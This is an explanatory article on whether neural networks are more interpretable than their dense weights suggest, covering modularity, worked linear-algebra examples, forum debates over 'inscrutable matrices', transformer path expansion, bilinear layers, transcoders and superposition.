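# Are neural networks more interpretable than their dense weights suggest?

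## What do dense, modular and compositional mean for a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It might turn the pixel values of a photograph into a score for each of a thousand kinds of object, or a stretch of text into a probability for every word that could come next. Engineers choose the function's general form, which has very many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers by changing them slightly, example after example, to improve the outputs. The trained network may work very well even though the people who trained it have little idea how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out how such networks work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms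 behind a network's capabilities, for scientific and engineering purposes.

A trained network is a set of matrices, some with millions of entries, almost none of them zero. Almost every number in one layer therefore has some influence on almost every number in the next. Some researchers think this isn't enough to conclude that the computation is a single tangle. Whether they are right depends partly on evidence and partly on the meaning of a few words, especially "modular".

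### Weights and activations

The plainest kind of network alternates two operations. It multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a list of constants, and then it applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every number in the result, one number at a time. With input x, one round of this gives

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

and a last matrix turns h into the output, y = W₂h + b₂. Each round is a *layer*, and each entry of h is a *neuron*, or unit. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some such function, depth would be pointless. W₂(W₁x) equals (W₂W₁)x, so a hundred purely linear layers compute nothing that a single matrix could not.

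The entries of the matrices, together with the added constants, are the network's *parameters*, or *weights*. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The entries of h are *activations*, which the network computes anew for each input. A weight matrix is *dense* when nearly all its entries are nonzero, so each neuron connects to nearly every neuron in the next layer, and *sparse* when most entries are zero. A dense layer between two rows of 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million weights. Density describes only the weights, so a dense matrix followed by ReLU can easily leave most neurons at zero on any one input.

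Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Feedforward layers of the form above come between the attention steps. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each feedforward layer as two learned matrices with, between them, a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately.

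### Three things called modularity

Someone who calls a network modular may only be referring to its architecture. Designers build networks from repeated blocks, so a transformer has layers and attention heads before training starts. This structure doesn't show whether each part has a single function. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to extend over several layers.

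*Structural modularity* is a property of the weights that training has produced. If we treat neurons as the nodes of a graph and weights as its links, the network is structurally modular when it falls into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives a definition of this kind, with dense connections within a module and sparse ones to the rest. The usual measure is a quantity called Q. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share one would expect after rewiring the graph at random while each node kept its number of links. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, work it out for two equal groups, each fully connected inside, with a fraction p of the possible links between them:

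Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is ½ when there are no links between the groups, about 0.41 when a tenth of the possible links between them are present, and 0 when all of them are. A dense matrix has all of these links, so anyone looking for structure in dense weights has to count strong links more than weak ones, or delete the weak ones first.

A network has *functional modularity* when different functions depend on different parts. The standard test is *ablation*, which means removing a part, or holding it at zero or at its average value, to see which functions suffer. One ablation is weak evidence, because the damaged function may just be more fragile than the others. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. Even double dissociation has critics, and Béna and Goodman cite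 work arguing that single lesions can mislead about causes. A quicker method is to group neurons that behave similarly. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) groups them both by how they respond to inputs and by how they affect outputs. The two approaches produce largely different groups, which is a reason to give ablation more weight.

The "part" in this definition can be a set of neurons or, as in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), a set of individual weights. It can also be a *subspace*, a set of directions in the space of activations that need not line up with any neuron.

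Clusters in a network's wiring need not have specialised functions. Béna and Goodman tested small networks made of two densely wired halves with few links between them, and found that this division did not generally make each half specialise. Parts of a network can also specialise without forming separate clusters, as a later example with eight weights shows.

### Composition is something else

A function is *compositional* if you can build it by feeding the outputs of simpler functions into other functions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses a principle commonly credited to the logician Gottlob Frege, that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together.

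Composition in series and division into parallel modules are different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The function (x₁ + x₂)² is a composition of two steps, adding the inputs and then squaring the sum. But it doesn't divide into one piece that handles x₁ and another that handles x₂, because its expansion contains the cross term 2x₁x₂. The pair of functions y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂ does divide this way, since each output depends on only one input, but it has no chain of steps.

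Every network with more than one layer is trivially compositional, because each layer feeds the next. Composition helps a reader understand the network when each step makes sense on its own, but layers need not be such steps. Gauderis and colleagues point out that several layers can be flattened into one, or a single layer spread over several, so depth is partly a choice of implementation.

### Two functions in eight dense weights

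Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and, for now, no nonlinear function. Writing matrices row by row, let

W₁ = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

W₂ = (1/√2) [[2, 2], [−3, 3]]

All eight weights are nonzero. Each hidden neuron draws on both inputs with equal strength, and each output draws on both hidden neurons with equal strength, so there are no clusters to find in the wiring. Yet multiplying the matrices gives

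W₂W₁ = ½ [[4, 0], [0, 6]] = diag(2, 3)

so the network computes y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂, two functions that never touch.

To see where the separation went, look at the hidden layer. The first neuron holds (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second holds (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so each of them mixes the inputs. But we can write the same pair of activations as

h = x₁ · (1, 1)/√2 + x₂ · (−1, 1)/√2

The first matrix rotates the inputs by 45 degrees, so the hidden layer h carries x₁ along one diagonal and x₂ along the other. The second matrix rotates them back, doubling one and tripling the other. Ablating a neuron therefore disrupts both functions, but ablating a diagonal direction (subtracting the part of h along it) removes exactly one.

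| Change to the hidden layer | y₁ | y₂ | Output for x = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2x₁ | 3x₂ | (2, 6) |
| First neuron set to zero | x₁ + x₂ | 1.5(x₁ + x₂) | (3, 4.5) |
| Second neuron set to zero | x₁ − x₂ | −1.5(x₁ − x₂) | (−1, 1.5) |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 removed | 0 | 3x₂ | (0, 6) |
| Direction (−1, 1)/√2 removed | 2x₁ | 0 | (2, 0) |

The last two rows show a double dissociation, even though neither neuron is specialised for one function. The same construction works at any size. A thousand unrelated functions of this simple kind can be combined in a network whose first matrix applies a dense rotation of a thousand-dimensional space and whose second matrix undoes it. That network has two million nonzero weights but still computes a thousand separate functions. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) make the general point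 that a computation can be modular even when no neuron is specialised. They also report such rotated modules in several kinds of trained network.

If we could choose new directions for the inputs and outputs as well as for the hidden layer, we could make any linear map look modular, because the singular value decomposition splits it into independent scalings. The separation in the example is meaningful because x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ stay fixed. The angle between the hidden directions also matters. If W₂ were any other invertible matrix, some pair of hidden directions would still let us delete one output and keep the other, but the two directions would generally not be perpendicular, and each output might depend on both inputs. Finding a separation means less when a method has more freedom to choose directions.

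### What the nonlinear function changes

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately between their matrices. A rotation that leaves a linear network's function unchanged can therefore change theirs. If we put ReLU between the matrices in the example and feed in x = (1, 2), the hidden values are −1/√2 and 3/√2. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the output is (3, 4.5), the same wrong output that ablating the first neuron caused. If the network had instead kept its two functions on separate neurons, with W₁ the identity and W₂ = diag(2, 3), ReLU would have left them separate, as 2·ReLU(x₁) and 3·ReLU(x₂).

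The remaining freedom depends on the activation function σ. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which invertible matrices A can be applied before σ and compensated for afterwards, meaning that some matrix B satisfies σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every h. If σ leaves its input unchanged, any invertible A works. If σ is the sigmoid, A can only be a permutation, which renumbers the neurons. ReLU also allows each neuron to be rescaled by a positive number, because doubling a value before or after ReLU gives the same result. The paper tests this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation.

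In current language models, how arbitrary the individual coordinates are depends on the part of the network. Many models, including the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, use gated feedforward layers, which multiply two sets of neuron values together. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the neurons in these layers can still only be renumbered and rescaled by nonzero numbers. Attention allows more freedom. A head takes a weighted average of value vectors and passes it through an output matrix, with no neuron-by-neuron function in between. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes how to rotate the value vectors and reverse the rotation in the output matrix without changing the result. The individual coordinates there are therefore as arbitrary as in the eight-weight example.

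The nonlinear function in the feedforward layers makes the neuron axes special, which is some reason to look at neurons first. Godfrey and colleagues found supporting evidence in image networks, where mixing neurons at random made them harder to interpret in a layer that ended in ReLU, and no harder in layers that did not. Even so, a neuron need not mean anything on its own, because a network can place a quantity along a direction that combines several neurons, or represent more quantities than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly (*superposition*). The theory limits how we can rewrite a trained network without changing its function, but does not predict which network training will produce.

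### What "interpretable" will mean

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as more precise control. Gauderis and colleagues also look for the shortest explanation that meets a minimum level of faithfulness, though they admit that length depends on the reader. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps match too.

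A network is interpretable to the extent that it has a description that is short enough for a person to use, matches the network's computation as well as its results, and is good enough for them to predict what the network will do or edit it deliberately. How interpretable a network is also depends on what the description is for.

A list of the small network's eight weights is faithful, but such a list would be useless for a network a thousand times as wide. "It doubles the first input and triples the second" is short and predicts every output, but it doesn't show where to intervene, and deleting the first neuron would spoil both functions. "The hidden layer holds x₁ along one diagonal and x₂ along the other, and the second matrix doubles the first and triples the second" meets all the conditions. In the wide version, writing down all thousand directions would take about as many numbers as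 one of the matrices. But a person who cares about one function needs only one direction and can leave the other 999 alone, which is most of the practical value of modules.

The small network has such a description because someone built it to have one. Training optimises for good outputs, and it may not produce a network that can be described this way. The question is whether the dense matrices of trained networks also have descriptions that are far shorter than the list of their weights but still accurate about what happens inside, and whether people can find them.

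## Why would a network be easier to understand than its weight matrices look?

People on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, often complain that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices", and usually advise building it from something more readable. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) attributes this view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and argues against it. The advice depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that the matrices themselves cause the difficulty, and that something more readable could do the same work.

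### Labels and structure

Models built from logic or probability are the usual candidates for a more readable alternative to neural networks. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that they only look more readable. His example is a small causal diagram, like those in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

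Anyone can read this diagram, but the model would make the same predictions if we replaced its labels with random strings. With different labels, the same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpretability is mostly about connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and a programmer's labels don't make that connection. Someone who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check that it tracks trees, just as they would with a neuron. If a learning algorithm produced a probabilistic model with a billion nodes, nobody would have written labels for them.

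The diagram is still partly useful when we delete the words. Suppose each of the five variables has two possible values. A table with a probability for every combination needs 31 independent numbers (2⁵ − 1). The diagram needs only 11: one for the season, two each for rain and sprinkler, four for wetness and two for slipperiness. A reader who doesn't know what the variables mean can see that the first affects the last only through the fourth, and can predict that holding the fourth fixed will block that influence.

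Tan Zhi Xuan, in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, calls this kind of readability *structural interpretability* and distinguishes it from *naming interpretability*, which is having informative names for the parts. In the eight-weight network above, the fact that the hidden layer carries x₁ along one diagonal is structural, whereas knowing that x₁ is a temperature would be naming.

Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, thinks Wentworth's argument is mainly about names. Some systems learn by searching for a short program that fits the data, and their designers can restrict the search to programs whose parts make sense. One such system learns to draw handwritten characters. Another describes a series of measurements, and a reader can tell from its program whether the series is periodic or has a trend. Xuan also points to large models that are useful and readable even though no single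 person understands every part of them, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan renderer and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator.

But people wrote those three systems, so the systems show that a large model can have a readable organisation, but not that a learning algorithm will find one. Xuan admits that automatic program search is still at an early stage. Another commenter doubted that a model of the whole world would be readable in the way a handwriting model is, since it might be a billion times more complicated. It is unclear, for example, what English names one would give to a physicist's intuitions.

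The same commenter thought Wentworth's title too strong, because size matters too. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters where a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the probabilistic model may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody can understand either. Others in the discussion also concluded that the difference in interpretability is one of degree.

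The designer of a large probabilistic model also knows from the start which inference algorithm runs on it, even if no one can interpret its nodes. Researchers studying a neural network lack that knowledge, and it would be major progress to discover that the network was internally running a known inference algorithm on a large probabilistic model.

That advantage is only partial, because a neural network is also a diagram of nodes in which each node depends directly on a limited set of others. But it does make structure useful in itself, even where nobody can name the parts.

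### Does the difficulty come from the subject matter?

1a3orn argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because of what they learn. A model that predicts text well has to capture a great deal about everything people write about, so 1a3orn predicts that any system that matches transformers at this task, whatever its form, will also be very hard to interpret at first.

1a3orn adds that intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple, uniform units, since both evolution and engineers have succeeded with such systems. Matrices may be the easiest of these systems to study. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and just measuring the strength of a connection between them can be a large project, whereas anyone with a network's file can read every weight exactly.

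Researchers have had some success interpreting networks and changing their behavior. 1a3orn cites neurons that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a maze-solving network that researchers redirected by changing a single activation. One of the maze researchers cautioned that in many mazes the method could direct the network to only about half of the locations.

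These successes show that dense matrices are partly readable, but not that the remaining difficulty comes from the subject matter. A network's description has to be long enough to cover what the network has learned, and the way the network stores that information can make the description longer. In superposition, for example, directions overlap, which makes two quantities hard to separate even if each is simple. A fair test would compare a neural model with a non-neural model that predicts the same text equally well, but nobody has a non-neural model that good.

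Brains are a useful comparison because they also learn about a complicated world. One commenter who had studied brains argued that they are easier to understand as systems than artificial networks are, because regions such as the substantia nigra do much the same job in the same place in different people, and even in different species. Anatomists can therefore reuse a map of one brain to study another, but retraining an artificial network can put the same function somewhere else or spread it over several layers.

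The commenter attributed this stability to the brain's limited ability to rewire itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because an artificial network's connections are also fixed and only their strengths change. But if stable, specialised regions make brains easier to study, some of the difficulty of understanding neural networks comes from how they are organised, not only from the information they contain.

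### Was a readable design possible all along?

If interpretability researchers succeed in translating a large network into a clear, high-level program, then a clear program for the task existed all along. Some commenters concluded that developers could have aimed for that program directly, without using weight matrices.

A program can exist and still be impractical to find, which is a problem for this argument. Any network of ReLU neurons is equivalent to a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. But 100 such neurons can have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the tree may be far too large to build. An algorithm that learns trees directly might never find it. Defenders of the direct route answer that a good interpretation is the algorithm the network uses, not just any equivalent. They also note that programmers wrote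 respectable chess evaluation rules by hand, though chess is a narrow domain and neural networks later outperformed and replaced those rules.

The argument resumed in August 2025, when a forum post asked whether inscrutability had been inevitable. An intelligent system needs an enormous number of everyday facts, such as that milk goes sour, and their exceptions. If programmers write them in by hand, the source code becomes too long to understand. If the system learns them, the learning algorithm may be short and clear, but what it learns will not be. A causal diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be no easier to understand than the matrices.

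Some people answered that safety comes from restricting how one builds something. For example, it is easy to write a program that certainly halts, even though it can be impossible to tell whether an arbitrary program will. However, *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* estimates that restricting a network to useful levels of sparsity makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient.

Others answered that nobody needed to read the facts. They had hoped, more modestly, for a system whose knowledge was opaque but whose goals and decision method were separate and clear. Language models aren't built this way, since one network holds the knowledge, the goals and the decision method. Even a separate goal would have to refer to things such as people or harm, so someone would still have to find those concepts in the opaque part and check that they had the intended meaning.

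### Rewriting the network as a smaller graph

None of this shows that trained networks have short descriptions. Some interpretability researchers claim that they do, and that one can rewrite a network as a compressed, modular graph of computations. They compare the task to recovering source code from a compiled program. Code in a programming language can still be hard to read, as minified JavaScript is. Good code also has functions that do one job each, sensible names, and not too many layers.

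Their reasons for optimism call for different kinds of evidence.

| Reason | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Any one question concerns only part of what the network computes | Keep only the part that seems relevant, and check its predictions on new inputs |
| Each block of the network uses only part of the information available to it | Replace the block with a simpler one, and measure how much the outputs change |
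| Training changes weights gradually, so it is unlikely to scramble them as encryption would | Follow a mechanism through saved copies of the network from different stages of training |
| The world is modular | Vary the structure of the task, and see whether the structure of the network follows |

The second reason leads to a concrete procedure. The blocks of a transformer read from and add to a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream. For small changes in its input, a block behaves approximately like a matrix J, which the singular value decomposition breaks into simple pieces:

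J ≈ s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + sₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each piece takes the input's component along a direction vᵢ, scales it by sᵢ, and writes the result along another direction uᵢ. If the shared list has 4,096 numbers, J has about 16.8 million entries. With k = 50, the approximation needs about 410,000 numbers, 2.4% as many. If the network performs almost as well with this approximation, the block was using only a small part of the stream on those inputs.

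Such a result would show compression but not modularity, because all 50 directions might serve every function. An approximation that works for small changes may also fail for large ones. Researchers also have to decide which outputs matter before discarding the rest as noise. One commenter doubted that they know this well enough, which is a serious problem if the aim is to find dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of. Another objection is that training may already have compressed the network about as much as possible.

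### Parameters, programs and functions

Many researchers at AI companies share a bolder hypothesis, that training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. Understanding this hypothesis requires distinguishing between a network's parameters, the function it computes, and its *effective program*. The function is the complete mapping from inputs to outputs. The effective program is the series of simpler operations the network uses to turn an input into an output.

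Many sets of parameters can implement the same program, since renumbering the neurons changes the matrices but not the computation. Many programs can also compute the same function. For example, addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, can be done by looking up the answer in a table with 113² = 12,769 entries, or by placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles.

Researchers found the second program in a small transformer. They trained it on a fraction of the possible sums, and at first it memorised them and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. At about the same time, a circular arrangement of the numbers appeared in its weights. The network represents a and b by sines and cosines, and combines them with identities such as

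cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is exactly 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With k = 40 it scores −0.61. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the correct answer stand out. Ablations confirmed that the network relies on these parts.

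A field-programmable gate array is a chip that leaves the factory as a uniform grid of logic components, which an engineer then configures as a particular circuit. A network's architecture is like the grid, and its weights are like the engineer's settings. Calling the architecture compositional is trivial, because that is equally true of a network with random weights. The hypothesis is that training sets the weights to implement a simple program, and that could easily be false.

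Almost no functions can be computed by a short program. A function that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Suppose a short program has 1,000 steps, each of which combines two values chosen from the inputs and the results of earlier steps. A step has 16 possible operations and at most 1,019 choices for each value, which makes fewer than 2²⁴ possibilities. There are therefore fewer than 2^24,000 such programs, enough for only a tiny fraction of the functions. If the tasks we train networks on were arbitrary functions, there would usually be no short program to find.

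Even when a short program exists, training might not find it. In the addition experiment, the memorised solution already fitted the training data almost perfectly, so a better fit can't explain why the network moved away from it. The network was small and was trained with strong regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. Ordinary training may discourage them less, and results this clean are rare in larger networks.

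Defenders of the hypothesis reply that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. In one experiment, neuroscientists applied their usual methods to a simulated microprocessor that ran old video games. They disabled transistors one at a time but couldn't figure out how the chip worked, even though it was running programs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things could be like a transistor that several games use.

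The comparison with the chip is a good reason not to treat messy neurons as proof that a network has no program. But engineers knew from the chip's design that it ran programs, and nobody knows that about a language model. The hypothesis also lacks a precise definition of a program for networks whose weights vary continuously, with no obvious point where one program becomes another. For now, the way to test it is to propose a program for a particular network and check whether its intermediate steps match the network's.

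## What can be read from a network's architecture and weights?

A transformer's architecture fixes the routes that information can take, which limits the programs the transformer could be running. The weights determine how strong each route is. Most attempts to read a transformer this way build on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which showed how to rewrite a small transformer as a sum of routes from input to output, each with its own matrix.

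### Routes through a transformer

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and starts with one vector for each token. This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the network's shared list of numbers. Each attention head and each feedforward layer (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) multiplies the list by a matrix to get its input, computes a result and adds it to the list. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list into a *logit*, or score, for every token that could come next.

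Since components only add to the stream, we can follow their contributions separately. Let t be a vector with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. W_E is the matrix that looks up the token's starting vector, and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. In a model with one attention layer and one MLP, and without the rescaling steps that most transformers include,

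x₀ = W_E t

x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + MLP(x₁)

Multiplying x₂ by W_U then gives

logits = W_U W_E t + W_U · attention(x₀) + W_U · MLP(x₁)

This is the *path expansion* of the model, and its terms are the direct path, the attention path and the MLP path. The direct path is a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The three terms add up at the output, but they aren't independent, because the MLP's input includes the attention layer's output.

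The attention path breaks down further. At each position q in the text, a head scores every position k up to and including q, and turns the scores into shares A that add up to 1. It then adds to the stream a mixture of what it finds at those positions, in proportion to the shares. Its query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine the scores. Its value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it moves. If we substitute W_E t for each vector, we get

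score(q, k) = t_qᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_k

effect on the logits at q = Σₖ A_qk (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_k

The query-key product, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, has one number for each pair of tokens, which measures how strongly one attends to the other. The output-value product, W_U W_O W_V W_E, also has one number for each pair, which measures how much attending to one token raises the other's score as the next token. Both products contain only parameters, so anyone with the weights can compute them without running the network on any text.

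These tables can explain odd behaviour. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", which raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The effect on the output depends only on the token the head attends to, so the same head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found mistakes of this kind in their one-layer models.

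The tables alone don't determine the output, because a head's attention shares add up to 1, so the attention one token receives depends on the other tokens in the text. The tables are also very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one output-value product has 2.5 billion entries, although a typical head computes it from matrices that pass through only 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding such a model to understanding a large database, because they knew how every entry worked but there were far too many to keep in mind.

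The same multiplication works between any two components. If one component adds to the residual stream along a direction d, and a later one takes its input along a direction e, the *virtual weight* between them is the dot product e · d, which is zero if the directions are perpendicular. The stream's axes are as arbitrary as those in the eight-weight network, and rotating them changes the raw weights connected to the stream. The virtual weights stay the same because d and e rotate together, which leaves their dot product unchanged.

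Path expansion becomes less practical as models get deeper because the number of paths grows exponentially. With 12 heads in each layer and no MLPs, a one-layer model has 13 paths from input to output, since information can go through any head or skip them all. Two layers have 13² = 169 paths, and twelve layers have about 2.3 × 10¹³. Many of these paths may not matter. In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads in a row usually contributed little directly to the logits, although first-layer heads strongly affected where second-layer heads attended.

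Individual heads can still be readable in a larger model. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. They multiplied each head's value and output matrices and used singular value decomposition to split the product into 64 pairs of input and output directions. They described each direction as a mixture of a few text concepts. For one direction, these were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". They could strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining by changing the corresponding singular value.

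The method uses no image dataset, but it needs CLIP's text encoder to supply the names, and most networks have no equivalent. It also favours concepts that resemble those it has already chosen, so the lists are tidy partly because of how it selects concepts. The successful edits are better evidence than the lists that the directions mean something.

### Feedforward layers without a threshold

Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness. ReLU makes it impossible to treat each input to a neuron separately. If one input contributes 1 and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs 0, although the first input alone would have produced 1. We can read from the weights what each input adds to the neuron's total, but that input's effect on the output depends on the other inputs.

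One response is to change the layer. A gated layer passes one of its two sets of neuron values through a nonlinear function before multiplying them together. A *bilinear layer* leaves that function out, so each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. Every output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which we can write as

output = xᵀ B x

where B is a symmetric table with a number for each pair. This table is an exact description of how the layer computes that output, on every possible input. Its eigenvectors simplify it further, by turning the output into a sum of squares along perpendicular directions. For example, take a unit that responds only when both of its inputs are present:

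x₁x₂ = ½ [(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ½ [(x₁ − x₂)/√2]²

The eigenvalues are ½ and −½. If only x₁ is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both inputs equal 1, the second square is zero and the output is 1.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One output feature responds to a negation such as "not" combined with negative sentiment, and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its table has two eigenvalues much larger than the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone affects the two corresponding directions equally, so their effects cancel, but adding a negation strengthens the positive one.

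Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, but the tables were often simple elsewhere too. In three models with up to 16 layers, most output features could be approximated with two eigenvectors each, with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. They also tried a public challenge to work out the hidden rule behind an image classifier, which earlier solvers had done using the dataset and a hint. The original classifier was not bilinear, so they could not read its weights this way. They trained a bilinear network on the same task instead, and its main eigenvector revealed the rule, which was similarity to one particular picture of a 1 or to its negative.

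Using bilinear layers seems to sacrifice little performance. Pearce and colleagues report that they reach the same loss as standard gated layers when trained for the same time, and slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse, and proposes a different activation function to fix this while keeping the readable structure.

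A harder problem is that the exact description covers only one layer. In a network 256 numbers wide, the table for all of a layer's outputs has 256³ entries, about 17 million. Two such layers in a row multiply inputs four at a time, so their combined table has 256⁵ entries, about 1.1 trillion. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids building the combined table by calculating with the layers' smaller tables. This helps with comparing networks, but it doesn't give a person a shorter description to read.

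Researchers also have to choose which output directions to study. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained on activations, so the method still depended on data. This research is also young. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) surveys uses of such tables at every stage of building a language model and finds that interpretability is one of the least developed.

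### Strong weights that mislead

For networks that already exist, researchers can replace the MLP with an approximation that is easier to read. A *transcoder* is trained to give the same outputs as an MLP, using many more units, of which only a few are active at once. Each unit represents a *feature*, a quantity such as "this text is in French", and has one direction for its input and another for its output. The contribution of a feature to a later one is

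(activation of the earlier feature) × (virtual weight between them)

The virtual weight stays the same even as the activation changes with the text. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) claims that, in vision transformers, the weights of a related kind of transcoder directly show how concepts interact in general.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for caution. Its method selects tokens and earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to a given feature, assuming that only outliers are meaningful. It then runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps the token only if the feature becomes active. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

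The weights into a Gemma feature for the word "all" only partly show what activates it. The feature is in layer 20 and has strong virtual weights from features in layers 16 and 18, both of which contributed strongly to its activation on the prompt "The team completed all". But the tokens with the largest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. The largest contribution on the prompt came from the token "all" itself, which was not among those top tokens.

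We should expect some misleading outliers. The researchers' cutoff for GPT-2 was four standard deviations above the average, and among 50,000 normally distributed numbers, one or two would exceed that by chance alone. Links between features can also mislead. For example, a feature for questions and FAQ pages has a strong link to one that responds to insects living on plants.

Running the model on single tokens rules out many spurious connections, but it can also reject connections that might be real. For example, a feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to a feature for Python plotting code, but neither word alone activates the plotting-code feature. That feature may need surrounding code as well, which can't be determined from the weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found the middle layers of Gemma and Llama especially hard to interpret because many features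 there respond only in particular contexts. Features that couldn't be explained from the weights also had poor descriptions based on activations, so the difficulty doesn't come only from reading weights.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition would produce many of these false links. Superposition is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along an axis, their dot product is one coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. In 256 dimensions, the dot product therefore has a typical size of 1/16.

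Suppose a network gives 4,096 features random directions in 256 dimensions, and measures each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. A feature with value 1 gives a reading of 1, plus interference from the other active features. Because the interference can be positive or negative, it partly cancels, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of active features. If four others have value 1, it is typically about √4/√256 = 0.125, and a threshold of 0.5 will nearly always show correctly whether the feature is active. With 64 others the interference is about 0.5, and with 256 it is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

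Whole computations can share neurons in a similar way. A mathematical construction packs many small networks into a larger one by giving each small network its own random directions in the residual stream. It spreads copies of each small network's neurons over several shared neurons and averages the copies to reduce interference. If there are T small networks with n parameters each, and only k run at once, the large network needs roughly k × T × n parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 million parameters, it could hold about 1,000 networks of 1,000 parameters each, with 10 running at a time. The construction shows that circuits can be in superposition, but it doesn't show that training produces such circuits. Even in this construction, the small networks can't have more parameters in total than the large one.

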